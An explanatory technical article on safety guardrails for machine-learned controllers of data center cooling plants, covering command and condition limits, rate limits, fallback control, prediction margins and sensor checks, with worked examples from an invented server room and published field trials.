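# Safety Guardrails for Learned Controllers of Cooling and Power Plant

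## How a learned controller acts on a plant, and what can go wrong

A learned controller is a program that runs physical equipment using a control rule, or a model of the equipment, that engineers fitted to data instead of writing by hand. The equipment, such as chillers, pumps, fans, valves and generators, is called the plant. Since the late 2010s, companies have used learned controllers to cool data centers and large buildings, mainly to save electricity. A guard is any rule between the learned controller and the plant that can change, delay or refuse a command. Most guards are simple rules that predate machine learning, such as a maximum temperature setting, a limit on how fast a valve may move, or a required wait after a change. They matter more with a learned controller because it can send commands that no engineer wrote or anticipated.

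### Where the heat goes

Almost all the electricity that a server draws turns into heat. The Federal Energy Management Program's *Cooling Water Efficiency Opportunities for Federal Data Centers* describes the usual route this heat takes out of the building. Air-conditioning units transfer heat from the room to a loop of chilled water. A chiller moves it from the chilled water to a second loop, the condenser water. That water carries it to a cooling tower, where evaporation releases it to the outside air.

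Server racks stand in rows between cold aisles, where the servers draw in air, and hot aisles, where they blow it out. An air handling unit pulls in the hot air, passes it over a coil full of chilled water and sends it back cold. Its two adjustable settings are the fan speed and the water valve opening. The chiller moves heat from the chilled water to warmer water. It does this with a compressor and a refrigerant that takes heat out of the chilled water, as EPA's *Chilled Water Systems* (2012) explains. Some plants can bypass the chiller in mild weather and let the cooling tower cool the chilled water directly. Most of Meta's data centers instead draw in outdoor air and cool it by evaporation.

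These parts are tightly coupled. *Supervisory Control Strategies and Optimization*, a handbook chapter from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, describes what happens when the load in an air-conditioned building rises. The rooms warm up, so dampers open and the supply fan speeds up. More air crosses the cooling coils, so their water valves open. More or warmer water returns to the chiller, which works harder and rejects more heat. The tower fans then speed up, and at some point another chiller has to start. Each response has its own delay, so a command to one machine adds load to another some minutes later.

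The coupling is also the source of the savings. Colder condenser water takes more fan power at the tower but reduces compressor power at the chiller. The best balance shifts with weather and load, and hand-written rules only approximate it.

### Who commands what

Four layers of control sit on top of one another in a typical installation, and the learned controller is usually the highest.

The lowest layer of control is equipment protection, which is built into the machines and overrides every layer above it. Trane's *Compressor Starts per Hour RTAC*, a support note from the chiller manufacturer, describes a timer that keeps each compressor's starts at least five minutes apart. On another model, according to Trane's *Anti Recycle Timers CGAM*, a compressor must normally run for two minutes once it starts, and that timer is not adjustable.

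The local controllers come next. Each one holds a single setpoint, a target value such as a supply air temperature, by moving a valve, damper or fan. The common type is the PID controller, which corrects according to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a Google server floor with one hand-tuned PID controller per air handling unit. The controllers worked independently, so some units could end up nearly idle while others ran at full capacity, and a supervisory program had to rebalance them.

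The third layer is the building management system, which runs a sequence of operations, a set of written rules for when to switch equipment on and off and which setpoints to give it. Designers often improvise these rules, and ASHRAE publishes Guideline 36 to standardize them. Conventional control already includes many safeguards, as the chilled-water addendum that ASHRAE (2021) approved shows. The addendum specifies a maximum chilled water setpoint (typically 60 °F, about 16 °C), an outdoor temperature below which the chillers stay off, a minimum water flow for each chiller and a minimum temperature difference between the condenser side and the chilled water side. It also covers two control loops that can conflict, one that drives the tower fans to hold the condenser water temperature and another that protects the chiller from condenser water that is too cold. Under the guideline, designers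 route the chiller's protection signal through the central control system so that the two loops do not drive the same equipment in opposite directions.

The learned controller sits at the top of the control hierarchy and sends setpoints every few minutes. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials in two commercial buildings. Every five minutes, the controller sent twelve values, including the chillers' water temperatures, the condenser water flow and the number of chillers to run. The building management system checked each command and could modify it before passing it on. It accepted commands only after its operator had flipped a switch, and otherwise the ordinary sequence of operations ran the plant.

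Some learned controllers act at a lower level. The one that Lazic and colleagues tested replaced the PID controllers and set fan speeds and valve openings itself every 30 seconds. A reviewer should establish early which level a controller acts at, because a program that commands a valve directly has fewer conventional control layers beneath it than one that suggests a water temperature.

### Learning which commands to send

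Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program learns to choose commands from a numerical score of their results. Four terms cover most of it, and the system of Luo and colleagues supplies an instance of each. The state is what the program knows at the moment of decision, in their case 50 sensor readings. The action is what it sends, here the twelve values. The reward is the score for each step: the energy that the plant used in those five minutes, with a minus sign in front. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

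E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

Offline training uses existing records, typically logs from the conventional controller, and so puts the plant at no risk. But these logs are poor training data. A sequence of operations always gives the same command in the same situation, so many of its commands hardly vary, and the logs cannot show what a different command would have done. Luo and colleagues found that models trained on these logs often ignored the commands completely and predicted from the state alone. The predictions still scored well, but a controller could not use such a model to choose between commands, because the model would predict the same outcome for each of them.

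The remedy is exploration, which means deliberately sending commands with uncertain results. Luo and colleagues explored on 5% of decisions. They discarded the conventional controller's logs, which held about ten times as much data as their own program had produced, to teach their model some of the relationships it had missed.

Lazic and colleagues measured the difference. They trained one model on three hours of random exploration and another on a week of PID logs, 56 times as much data, then let each control the floor's cooling for about a day. With temperature and pressure close to target, the cost of fan power and water averaged 110.2 for the exploration model and 117.9 for the model trained on logs. It was 140.4 for a third model, trained on three hours in which the program always sent the command it currently rated best, without exploring. One day per model on one floor is weak evidence,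 since weather and server load differ between days, but the models ranked in the same order in all four combinations of high and low water temperature and high and low server load.

So exploration is useful, but it is also the riskiest thing a learned controller does, because nobody yet knows what an exploratory command will do. Lazic and colleagues kept their random commands within a safe range and limited the size of each change. Meta's engineers avoided exploring on the real plant, citing the risk of thermal harm from learning online. They instead trained a policy for the supply airflow in a physics-based simulator, starting from recorded conditions. The risk then lies in the simulator's errors, because wherever the simulator differs from the real plant, the policy can be no better than the simulator.

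### A learned policy or a learned model

Model-predictive control is the main alternative to a learned policy. *DataCenterGym* (2026), which describes a simulator for data center scheduling, defines it as solving a constrained optimization problem over a limited future period and planning again at every step with new observations. The method does not require learning. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that engineers have long run chiller plants this way, using physics-based models and forecasts of load and weather.

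In the Google floor experiment, the learned part of the controller was a linear model that predicted temperatures and pressures from the previous five 30-second steps. At each step, the program searched for the cheapest sequence of fan and valve commands that kept the predictions near their targets, then sent only the first command. Repeating the search every 30 seconds limits the damage from model errors and from disturbances (changes the controller does not choose, such as a jump in server load).

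A learned policy does not need such a search. A neural network takes in the sensor readings and outputs a setpoint. Model-predictive control also produces a forecast with each command, which an engineer can log and compare with what happened to notice when the two diverge. A learned policy alone outputs only the setpoint, so any guard that relies on a forecast needs a separate model to produce it.

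The line between reinforcement learning and predictive control is blurry. Luo and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning, but it has no policy network. At each step it generates up to 100,000 candidate commands, predicts the energy use and critical sensor readings for each over the next 15 minutes, discards those likely to break a limit and picks from the rest. They describe the algorithm as similar to the one in Google's autonomous data center cooling system. However, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it is not predictive control. The label is a bad guide to which guards a system needs, so it is better to ask what engineers fitted to data and whether the program makes predictions that someone can check.

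### The harms

Overheating is the obvious risk. *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design* (Van Geet and Sickinger, 2024) gives ASHRAE's recommended range for air entering servers as 18 to 27 °C. Manufacturers have tested that their machines function within wider "allowable" ranges, 15 to 32 °C for the strictest class of equipment, but this does not guarantee reliability. In June 2026 chillers failed at the data center of a hospital in Portsmouth, England, during record heat, and the hospital had to move some planned appointments, according to ServerNews' *Британская больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте* (2026).

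Loss of supply, when cold water, cold air or power stops arriving, is worse. ServerNews' *Зона недоступности* (2026) reported in July that power and cooling failures had disrupted a Google Cloud zone in the Netherlands for 14 hours and 55 minutes. There is no sign that a learned controller caused either incident, but a bad command could plausibly cause similar damage. A chilled water setpoint that is too low can freeze water in the chiller's evaporator. Too little flow can make the chiller's own protection shut it down, which saves the chiller but leaves the room without its cooling. Equipment protection therefore can't replace guards higher up.

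Rapid on-off cycling destroys compressors. A motor draws far more current when it starts than when it runs normally, and this current heats its windings. ACHR News' *The Benefits of Compressor Time Delay Relays* explains that a single start does no harm because the windings cool once the motor is up to speed, but a quick stop and restart leaves them no time to cool, so heat builds up. A timer can still permit too many starts. Trane's allows 10 or 11 an hour, but the maker of one type of starter recommends no more than four.

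Other equipment wears more slowly. Lazic and colleagues limited the size of fan and valve changes because large changes may degrade the hardware over time. An energy-based reward does not account for this wear, since the repairs are needed months later.

A controller can make a plant oscillate by acting again before its last change has taken effect. Suppose it lowers a setpoint, measures the temperature before the plant has responded, finds it still too high and lowers the setpoint again. Both changes then take effect together, the room gets too cold, and the controller overcorrects the other way. The average temperature can be acceptable even when the temperature crosses its limit on every swing. To prevent oscillation, ASHRAE's handbook chapter advises that the interval between setpoint changes should exceed the settling time of the loop underneath, and that coupled setpoints should not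 be changed at the same moment.

### Why a penalty in the reward is not enough

Designers can penalize harms by subtracting a large number from the reward whenever the room exceeds its limit. Training then maximizes the expected reward, but *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) points out that this does not guarantee that the constraints hold.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Say that a warmer setpoint saves 3 units of energy per step, that exceeding the limit costs 100 units, and that the warmer setpoint carries a 1% chance of exceeding it. The expected penalty is 0.01 × 100 = 1, which is less than the saving of 3, so the best policy is to take the risk every time. At one decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, that makes about three violations a day from a controller that has learned its task perfectly. In general, the risk pays off whenever

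probability of a violation < saving ÷ penalty.

Raising the penalty to 1,000 lowers the threshold from 3% to 0.3%. No finite penalty lowers it to zero.

The probability is also an estimate. A plant under competent conventional control seldom exceeds its limits, so its logs contain few examples of what leads up to a violation, and the estimate is least reliable in those conditions, where it matters most. Someone also has to choose the penalty. Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get specific values from the people who ran the buildings. They could readily say whether a situation was acceptable, but not what it was worth in energy.

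There is some evidence that correcting unsafe commands works better than shaping the reward. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026), a review of data center control, cites work in which imitating an existing controller first and then correcting unsafe commands cut thermal violations by a wide margin compared with reward shaping. Most of the research, however, has not been tested on real equipment. Of the 28 control studies the review classifies, 18 used simulation alone and 5 reached hardware or a working facility.

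A penalty is still useful because it steers the controller away from commands that a guard would have to stop, but it cannot stop those commands itself.

### The guards, in order

Installations differ, but a command typically meets the guards in this order:

1. A command limit is a fixed or computed bound on what the controller may send.
2. A rate limit bounds how much the command may change per step or per minute.
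3. A stability period makes the controller wait after a change, until a clock runs out or a test shows that the plant has settled.
4. A look-ahead check predicts the result of the command and blocks or alters it if the plant would break a condition limit, which is a bound on the plant's behavior, such as a maximum room temperature.
5. A fallback controller, usually the old sequence of operations, takes over when the guards refuse the learned controller's commands, when it fails or when an operator switches it off.

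Each occasion on which a guard changes or refuses a command is an intervention.

### A room to calculate with

One invented server room is enough to work out what each guard does. Its temperature y is the temperature of the air entering the servers, and the condition limit on y is 27 °C, the top of the recommended range. Every 5 minutes, the learned controller chooses the supply setpoint u, the temperature of the air that the cooling units deliver, between 18 and 25 °C. The disturbance is the heat offset d, the amount the air warms on its way to the servers, which is normally 2 °C but 4.5 °C after a jump in server load.

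Left alone, y moves toward u + d. It does so with a time constant of 10 minutes, which is the time that a simple plant takes to complete about 63% of its response to a sudden change. As an equation,

10 × dy/dt = (u + d) − y, with t in minutes.

Over one 5-minute step with u and d constant, the remaining gap shrinks by the factor e^(−5/10) = 0.607, so

new y = (u + d) + 0.607 × (old y − u − d).

About 39% of the gap closes in each step. In this model, y never overshoots the value it is approaching, so the highest temperature in any step occurs at its start or end, and checking those two moments is enough.

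| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Supply setpoint u | 18 to 25 °C |
| Heat offset d | 2 °C normally, 4.5 °C after a load jump |
| Limit on room temperature y | 27 °C |
| Time constant | 10 minutes |
| Time between decisions | 5 minutes |

The room is much simpler than a real one. It has a single temperature, while a real floor has many sensors. The supply air reaches its setpoint instantly, and nothing in the room wears out.

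For an ordinary step, take a setpoint of 22 °C and the normal offset. The room has settled at 22 + 2 = 24 °C. To save energy, the controller raises the setpoint to 23 °C, so the room now heads for 25 °C. Five minutes later

new y = 25 + 0.607 × (24 − 25) = 24.39 °C.

If the setpoint stays at 23 °C, the next step gives 25 + 0.607 × (24.39 − 25) = 24.63 °C. After the first five minutes, a thermometer would show a rise of 0.4 °C, though the change will eventually raise the temperature by 1 °C.

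## Setting hard limits on commands and plant conditions

The controller in the example room chooses the supply setpoint but only influences the room's temperature, which also depends on how hard the servers work and takes time to respond. A guard can enforce a command limit with certainty, because it only has to compare a number with a bound before sending it. It can enforce a condition limit only as well as someone can predict the plant, and sometimes no command can keep the plant within the limit. *From Detection to Action* (2026) includes a simulated chemical reactor whose heat transfer gets worse as fouling builds up. Its cooling rose step by step to the maximum, but the temperature still passed the safety threshold, and by then no command could have met the limit.

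### From hazards to limits

Engineers start by listing hazards, the specific ways equipment could break or people could be harmed. If the controller can rule out a hazard through its commands alone, they set a command limit. If the outcome also depends on load, weather or another machine, they set a condition limit, usually with a looser command limit as a backstop. They then choose which layer will enforce each limit, and finally check that the plant can meet all the limits at once.

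A short list of limits for a chilled water plant might look like this. The 40 °F and 700-gallon bounds come from the command ranges Luo and colleagues give for one of their trial buildings, and the rest is illustrative.

| Hazard | Limit | Kind | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water freezes in the chiller | Chilled water setpoint at least 40 °F (4.4 °C) | Command | Building management system, above the chiller's own protection |
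| A running chiller gets too little water | Pump flow setpoint at least 700 gallons per minute | Command | Building management system |
| A running chiller gets too little water | Measured flow above the chiller's minimum | Condition | The chiller's own protection |
| Servers overheat | Air entering the servers at most 27 °C | Condition | Look-ahead check, then the fallback controller |
| Frequent starts wear out a compressor | Minimum time between starts | Command | Compressor timer and building management system |

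Low flow appears twice because a command to pump water does not guarantee that water moves. A valve may be stuck shut, and only a flow meter would show it.

A good rule is to enforce each limit at the lowest layer that has the information to check it, because the lower layers keep working when the network or the learned controller fails. The building management system can check a bound on a single setpoint by itself, but a limit that depends on a forecast needs to be checked by the computer that makes the forecast.

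Repeating the command limits inside the learned controller helps because it then searches only among commands the plant will accept. Otherwise the guard keeps changing its commands, and the controller may learn from results it attributes to commands the plant never received. The hotel system in *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) avoids this misattribution by recording the command the valve executed. Every command in that system also passes through a "safety envelope" of fixed rules, which training cannot loosen. The controller has run only in shadow mode, where the software logs its commands for 104 units without executing them, so the envelope has never had to protect a real room.

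Limits on plant conditions take more care to write down than limits on commands. Luo and colleagues required each one to apply to a specific sensor that the controller's commands could affect. This is a useful test because a limit on anything else can only produce alarms. The bound may also vary. One temperature limit in their trials was the smaller of a fixed ceiling and a sliding value plus 3 degrees, where the sliding value followed a straight line between two endpoints. A reviewer could not work out this rule from a list entry that reads only "maximum water temperature". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the sliding value falls from 50 °F when it is 60 °F outdoors to 42 °F when it is 80 °F outdoors, and the ceiling is 48 °F. At 70 °F outdoors, the sliding value is 46 °F. Adding 3 degrees gives 49 °F, which is above the ceiling, so the limit is 48 °F.

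### A legal command that overheats the room

In the example room, the condition limit is 27 °C and the air normally warms by 2 °C on its way to the servers. A command limit of 25 °C looks right, because

25 + 2 = 27 °C,

and the room settles exactly at its limit. After a jump in server load, the air warms by 4.5 °C instead. The same setpoint now leads to

25 + 4.5 = 29.5 °C.

The room passes 27 °C immediately, even though the controller never breaks its command limit. The temperature reaches 27.98 °C after five minutes and 28.58 °C after ten, and continues to rise toward 29.5 °C.

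One fix is to set the limit for the worst case, at 27 − 4.5 = 22.5 °C. This is safe as long as the offset stays at 4.5 °C or less, but it gives up 2.5 °C of possible savings all day to guard against an occasional event. Another fix is to compute the limit as 27 − d, where d is the measured heat offset. This recovers the savings, but it adds a sensor that can fail, and it cannot take effect before the next decision.

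A compromise is to choose a fixed limit that leaves just enough time to react. At 24 °C the room normally settles at 26 °C, and if the load then jumps, the temperature five minutes later is

28.5 + 0.607 × (26 − 28.5) = 26.98 °C.

That is barely under the limit. The next command must lower the setpoint to about 22.5 °C or below, and a safeguard other than the command limit must ensure that it does.

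A field trial in a house shows the same gap between a safe command and a good outcome. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) compares two controllers that each ran for about a month in an occupied Indiana house heated by a heat pump. One used model-predictive control and the other reinforcement learning, and both sent temperature setpoints to the thermostat. A fixed rule kept both from sending setpoints below 17 °C.

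The 17 °C floor ruled out dangerous cold. It did not depend on the learned model, so it remained valid when the model drifted during the trial. One of the model's parameters, the effective area through which the sun heats the house, became negative, which implied that sunshine cooled the house.

But the floor did not keep the occupants comfortable. They reported discomfort three times during the month of reinforcement learning. Two of those times, the setpoint and the indoor temperature were both 18 °C, which was a degree above the floor and matched the preference they had stated for that time. Compared with a constant setpoint, reinforcement learning cut the heat pump's energy use by 20.9%, and predictive control cut it by 18.1%. Part of this came from a colder house, which averaged 18.3 °C under reinforcement learning and 19.9 °C under the constant setpoint. When Mulayim and colleagues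 adjusted for indoor temperature, the savings fell to 8.0% for reinforcement learning and 11.3% for predictive control. A controller that saves energy by letting a temperature fall will tend to let it fall toward the lower limit, so a limit meant to prevent damage should not also be the comfort standard.

### Clipping, refusing and holding

When a command falls outside its limit, a guard can clip it to the nearest allowed value. It can also refuse the command and use a preset safe value or the fallback controller's command instead. Or it can hold, keeping the last accepted command in force.

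Clipping suits a single setpoint that is slightly out of range. If the controller outputs 25.4 °C and the limit is 25 °C, sending 25 °C changes the command only slightly and does no harm. If it outputs 60 °C, a sensor or the software is probably faulty, and clipping would send the warmest setting allowed because of that fault. A sensible guard therefore has a second, wider bound. It clips commands that fall between the two bounds and rejects anything beyond the wider one.

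Clipping also goes wrong when commands depend on one another. For example, a controller might plan to run one chiller instead of two and compensate with colder water at 38 °F. If a guard raises the water to 40 °F and leaves the rest of the plan alone, the plant runs one chiller without the planned compensation. Refusing the whole set of coupled commands is better. Luo and colleagues avoided the problem by building the limits into the search. Their program discarded forbidden values for one setting before going on to the next, so every complete candidate met the limits. This also cut the number of combinations in a coarse search from about 10 million to around 100,000.

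Holding the last command is right for a short gap, such as one lost message or one bad reading, as long as that command would stay safe through any disturbance likely to occur in the meantime. In the example room, with the setpoint held at 24 °C, a load jump raises the temperature to 26.98 °C after five minutes and 27.58 °C after ten, so the guard can safely hold for one decision but not two. With the setpoint at 25 °C, it cannot safely hold at all. At 22.5 °C, it can hold for as long as the offset stays within 4.5 °C. Each hold therefore needs a time limit, after which the fallback controller should take over.

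A hold can also happen by accident. If the network drops a command, the plant continues with the previous one while the log shows the new one. This matters more for a controller that keeps learning, because it trains on the false record. After communication or measurement failures caused five interruptions in the house, Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat and keeping the data only if the change took place.

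### The 2022 trials

Public evidence from real buildings is scarce. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a review by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of studies of reinforcement learning for building control had tested it in a real building. The 2022 report by DeepMind, Google and Trane on their trials is old for machine learning research, but it remains one of the most detailed accounts of running a learned controller under a long list of limits.

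The trials took place at a university chiller plant that cooled several campus buildings and at a commercial building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each trial lasted three months, in the season between warm and cool weather. The learned controller and Trane's rule-based controller alternated daily so that both ran under similar weather and weekly patterns of use. Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours after each handover, when the plant was still responding to the previous controller. They then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the two controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group.

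The learned controller used about 9% less energy than the rule-based controller at one site and 13% less at the other. This was a fairly tough comparison, because engineers had tuned the rule-based controller before the trials began. The savings were larger in cool weather and at low load. On hot, busy days the machines ran close to capacity, so the learned controller had fewer options.

The controller had to respect 59 limits on its commands and 24 on plant conditions. Luo and colleagues required a guarantee that it would never break a command limit, and they met this requirement by having it propose only commands within the limits. They did not require a guarantee for the condition limits, where the building managers accepted a small amount of violation. For those, the controller relied on its 15-minute forecasts of the highest or lowest reading of each limited sensor. Luo and colleagues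 used separate hand-written rules to choose how many chillers to run, because chillers could not switch on and off more than once every two hours.

Luo and colleagues report that the learned controller met the condition limits most of the time, at a rate comparable to the rule-based controller's. Both controllers broke some limits at times because the engineers had set those limits too tight. The result is encouraging but limited. The comparison covers one of the two trials and averages over its whole length, so it doesn't show how far a temperature went past its limit or how long it stayed there. The team also couldn't test its precautions one at a time, since weather and equipment kept changing and three months was too short. The trials are therefore evidence that the controller with all its precautions kept to the limits about as well as conventional control did, but they don't show which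 precautions were responsible.

Other results are more mixed. In *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), a case study from an Australian university, the learned controller used the chillers more efficiently than the rule-based one but more often broke a lower limit on the part-load ratio, the share of its capacity at which a chiller runs. The violations were short and came when the campus needed very little cooling, less than 300 kW. The study still reports that the learned controller adhered to its limits better overall, so it helps to check each limit separately.

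### When the limits leave nothing to choose

In some five-minute cycles of the 2022 trials, the learned controller produced no command because its filters had removed every candidate. The building's ordinary sequence of operations took over while the engineers looked for the cause, and they found sets of limits that contradicted one another.

Conflicts between the limits were understandable, because the facility managers had never before had to write down every unacceptable situation in advance as a set of inequalities. Some limits also depended on values the managers had picked themselves. Luo and colleagues traced each failure to the conflicting limits, then worked with Trane to decide which ones the plant really needed.

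The team also found limits that were too strict, though not contradictory. They regularly compared the program's decisions with those of the rule-based controller. Several times, the rule-based controller had taken an action that the program would also have taken if its limits had allowed it, so the engineers relaxed those limits. This test is sensible, but it treats the old controller's past actions as evidence of safety. Before relaxing a limit, someone should ask why it was set.

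Engineers can find many conflicts before switching anything on by checking whether at least one permitted command exists under each extreme disturbance. In the example room, with a heat offset of d °C, the setpoint must be at least 18 °C and at most (27 − d) °C, which is possible only if d is no more than 9. With a larger offset, no permitted command can keep the room within its limit in the long run, and the owner needs more cooling or less server load.

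If an energy-saving rule also forbids setpoints below 23 °C, any setpoint from 23 to 25 °C still works on an ordinary day. After a load jump, however, the room needs a setpoint of 22.5 °C or less, which the energy rule forbids, so no allowable setpoint remains. A week of testing in normal conditions would miss this conflict.

It helps to decide in advance which limits the controller may cross. *DataCenterGym* describes a form of predictive control that separates hard limits, which the optimizer may never cross, from soft limits, which it may cross with a penalty to its score that depends on how far it goes. Soft limits bring back the problem of choosing a penalty, so they should be used for comfort and efficiency, not to protect equipment from damage.

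The alternative is to rank the limits. Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints*, filter candidates through the limits from most to least important. If a limit would eliminate every remaining candidate, the program prefers those that break it the least, while all higher-ranked limits stay in force. In the example room with temperature ranked above the energy rule, the filter first keeps setpoints up to 22.5 °C. None of these reaches 23 °C, so it chooses 22.5 °C. With the ranking reversed, it chooses 23 °C and the room settles at 27.5 °C.

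Roldan Sanchez and colleagues tested this on a simple navigation problem in which a simulated vehicle could reach its goal only by leaving its lane or crossing a forbidden area. With progress toward the goal ranked first, their method reached it in all 40 runs and broke only the lower-ranked of the two limits each time. A weighted score that gave both limits the same weight also reached the goal, but it broke the higher-ranked limit in 31 of the 40 runs. A method that strictly enforced both limits never reached the goal. Weights tuned separately for each set of priorities worked as well as the ranking, but someone had to do the tuning and switch weights whenever the priorities changed. This two-dimensional toy problem, with exactly known limits, is much simpler than a chiller plant. Still, a facility manager can read and question a ranked list more easily than a set of weights.

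### A margin for prediction error

A condition limit is only as good as the prediction behind it. Luo and colleagues allowed for errors by training an ensemble, a group of models that make the same prediction independently. Theirs had ten neural networks of identical design, each with different random starting values and the training data in a different order. Where the ten agree, the program treats the prediction as reliable. Where they disagree, it keeps further away from the limit. The rule is to accept a command only if

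predicted mean + α × ensemble spread ≤ limit,

where the spread is the standard deviation of the ten predictions and α sets the amount of caution. In the trials α was 1. For a minimum, such as the lowest acceptable flow, the same reasoning means subtracting the spread instead of adding it.

Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45 °F and the networks' mean prediction for a command is 44.2 °F. If the spread, or disagreement between the networks, is 0.5 °F, the total is 44.2 + 0.5 = 44.7 °F and the command passes. If the spread is 1.0 °F, the total is 44.2 + 1.0 = 45.2 °F and the command fails.

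The program also used the same spread to choose among the remaining commands. In normal operation, it penalized commands whose predicted energy use varied across the networks, but when exploring, it favored them because trying uncertain commands provides the most information. The filter was applied first, so even exploratory commands had to keep their margin from the condition limits.

The margin works only if the spread is a fair measure of the real error. Even if errors are normally distributed around the mean prediction with a standard deviation equal to the spread, a command that only just passes with α = 1 would break the limit about 16% of the time. Raising α to 2 reduces this to about 2%. Most commands will have more room, but when a controller saves energy by running water warmer, that favors commands at the edge of the margin.

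The spread often doesn't match the size of the actual error. It measures how much the networks' predictions differ, and ten networks trained on the same data can all be wrong in the same way. *Calibrated bootstrap for uncertainty quantification in regression models* (2021) found that larger spreads went with larger errors, but that the spread systematically over- or understated the errors, depending on the model and the data. *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensembles in Multi-output Regression Task* (2023) found that the spreads in an aerodynamics task were too wide, which would make a guard too strict. Multiplying them by a constant largely corrected this.

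An engineer can check the scale with data that the networks have not seen. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), which tests a model of a robot's movements, divides the mean absolute error by the mean predicted spread to get an overconfidence factor. For normally distributed errors, a well-scaled spread gives a factor of about 0.8. If the water temperature predictions are off by 0.8 °F on average and the spread averages 0.5 °F, the factor is 1.6, twice what it should be, so α needs to double for the same protection. The command that passed with a spread of 0.5 °F now scores 44.2 + 2 × 0.5 = 45.2 °F and fails.

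Rescaling does not help in conditions unlike those in the data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that uncertainty estimates fail when inputs are far from the training data, where a model's confidence no longer indicates whether it is right. For a cooling plant, the margin is therefore least trustworthy in a record heat wave or after a major equipment fault.

Choosing the best of many candidates also makes the program more likely to pick a command that the model has wrongly approved. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 candidate commands would break the limit, and the model wrongly approves 1% of those. Ten bad commands then get through, among about 99,000 good ones. If the program picked at random, it would almost never choose a bad one. But it picks the cheapest, and if the limit is a maximum water temperature, the commands that break it are likely to be the cheapest of all, so the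 program could choose one of the ten nearly every time.

Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark for automated aircraft wing design, notes that the gap between the predicted and true quality of the top-scoring design grows with the number of candidates and the size of the model's errors. It also notes that designs whose failures the model misses have an advantage, because their scores do not reflect those failures. Good average accuracy does not prevent the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is almost perfectly accurate on past data from randomly assigned choices, but none of the predicted benefit of its top-ranked choice is real. A reviewer should therefore ask for the model's errors on the commands the controller actually chose, rather than on past data in general.

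### Staying close to the data

If predictions are worst far from past experience, one remedy is to limit how far the controller may depart from it. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, published in January 2026, applies such limits in a study of Frontier, a liquid-cooled supercomputer at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The study replayed records from 2023 and did not control the cooling system. For each of 49,869 ten-minute intervals, a learned model estimated how much power the cooling would have used with a slightly warmer supply temperature or slightly lower flows.

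Every hypothetical change had to pass five guardrails:

- The ratio of total power to computing power had to be at least 1, since a lower value would mean that the cooling used negative power.
- The total heat removed had to stay close to its recorded level.
- The returning coolant in each loop had to be warmer than the supply by a minimum amount.
- Each loop had to keep at least 90% of its recorded flow.
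- The supply temperature had to stay under a cap.

The cap and the flow minimum are ordinary command limits. The power ratio limit is a check on the model, since it rules out predictions that no real plant could match.

A second, stricter set of filters required four quantities, including supply temperature and total flow, to lie between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data. It also required a minimum predicted saving and limited how quickly changes could follow one another. Before these filters, the estimated saving for the year, capped at the energy the model considered wasted, was 82.1 MWh. The filters reduced it by 84% to 13.4 MWh, worth about $810, from changes in 3.6% of the intervals. Some of the excluded saving was probably never real, since the model's typical error was about as large as many of the savings. Some may have been real, but a replay can't show how much.

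The percentile check takes little effort and is worth copying, but it tests each quantity separately. A low flow may be normal at night and a warm supply normal in August, so the two together would pass the check even if that combination had never occurred.

The replay also kept the returning coolant's temperature as recorded, even when it lowered the flow. On Frontier itself, the computers would still give off the same heat, but into less coolant. At 95% of the flow and the same supply temperature, the coolant would warm by about 5% more on its way through. The study's finding that no recommended change broke a guardrail therefore follows from how the replay was built, and is not evidence of how hot the hardware would have become.

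### Checking the readings

Limits on plant conditions depend on sensors, which can fail in several ways in real buildings. Luo and colleagues found missing data, physically implausible values, sudden jumps, sensors stuck at one value, and sensors whose units differed from those in the limits. Mismatched units are especially dangerous because they can disable a limit without any warning. Water at 10 °C (50 °F) exceeds a 45 °F maximum, but a program that compares 10 with 45 will approve it.

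The thresholds for these checks can come from the physics of the plant. In the example room, the temperature can change by at most 3.7 °C in five minutes, which is 39% of the gap between the coldest possible room (20 °C) and the hottest temperature it could be heading for (29.5 °C). A reading that jumps by 5 °C in that time is wrong. The guard can use the controller's commands to detect a stuck sensor. Raising the setpoint by 1 °C in a settled room should raise the temperature by 0.39 °C within five minutes. If a thermometer that shows tenths of a degree does not move at all, either it has stuck or the command never arrived.

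How a missing reading should be handled depends on its use. The trials' program filled short gaps with a recent value. The hotel system of Ali and colleagues fills them with the sensor's typical value for that time of day, based on about three days of history. Both methods are reasonable for a forecast, but a typical value is a poor substitute when checking a condition limit, because it makes the room look normal when its actual condition is unknown. It is safer to assume the worst that could have happened since the last good reading. A room that settled at 26 °C with the setpoint at 24 °C could have reached 26.98 °C five minutes later, so the guard should use 26.98 °C.

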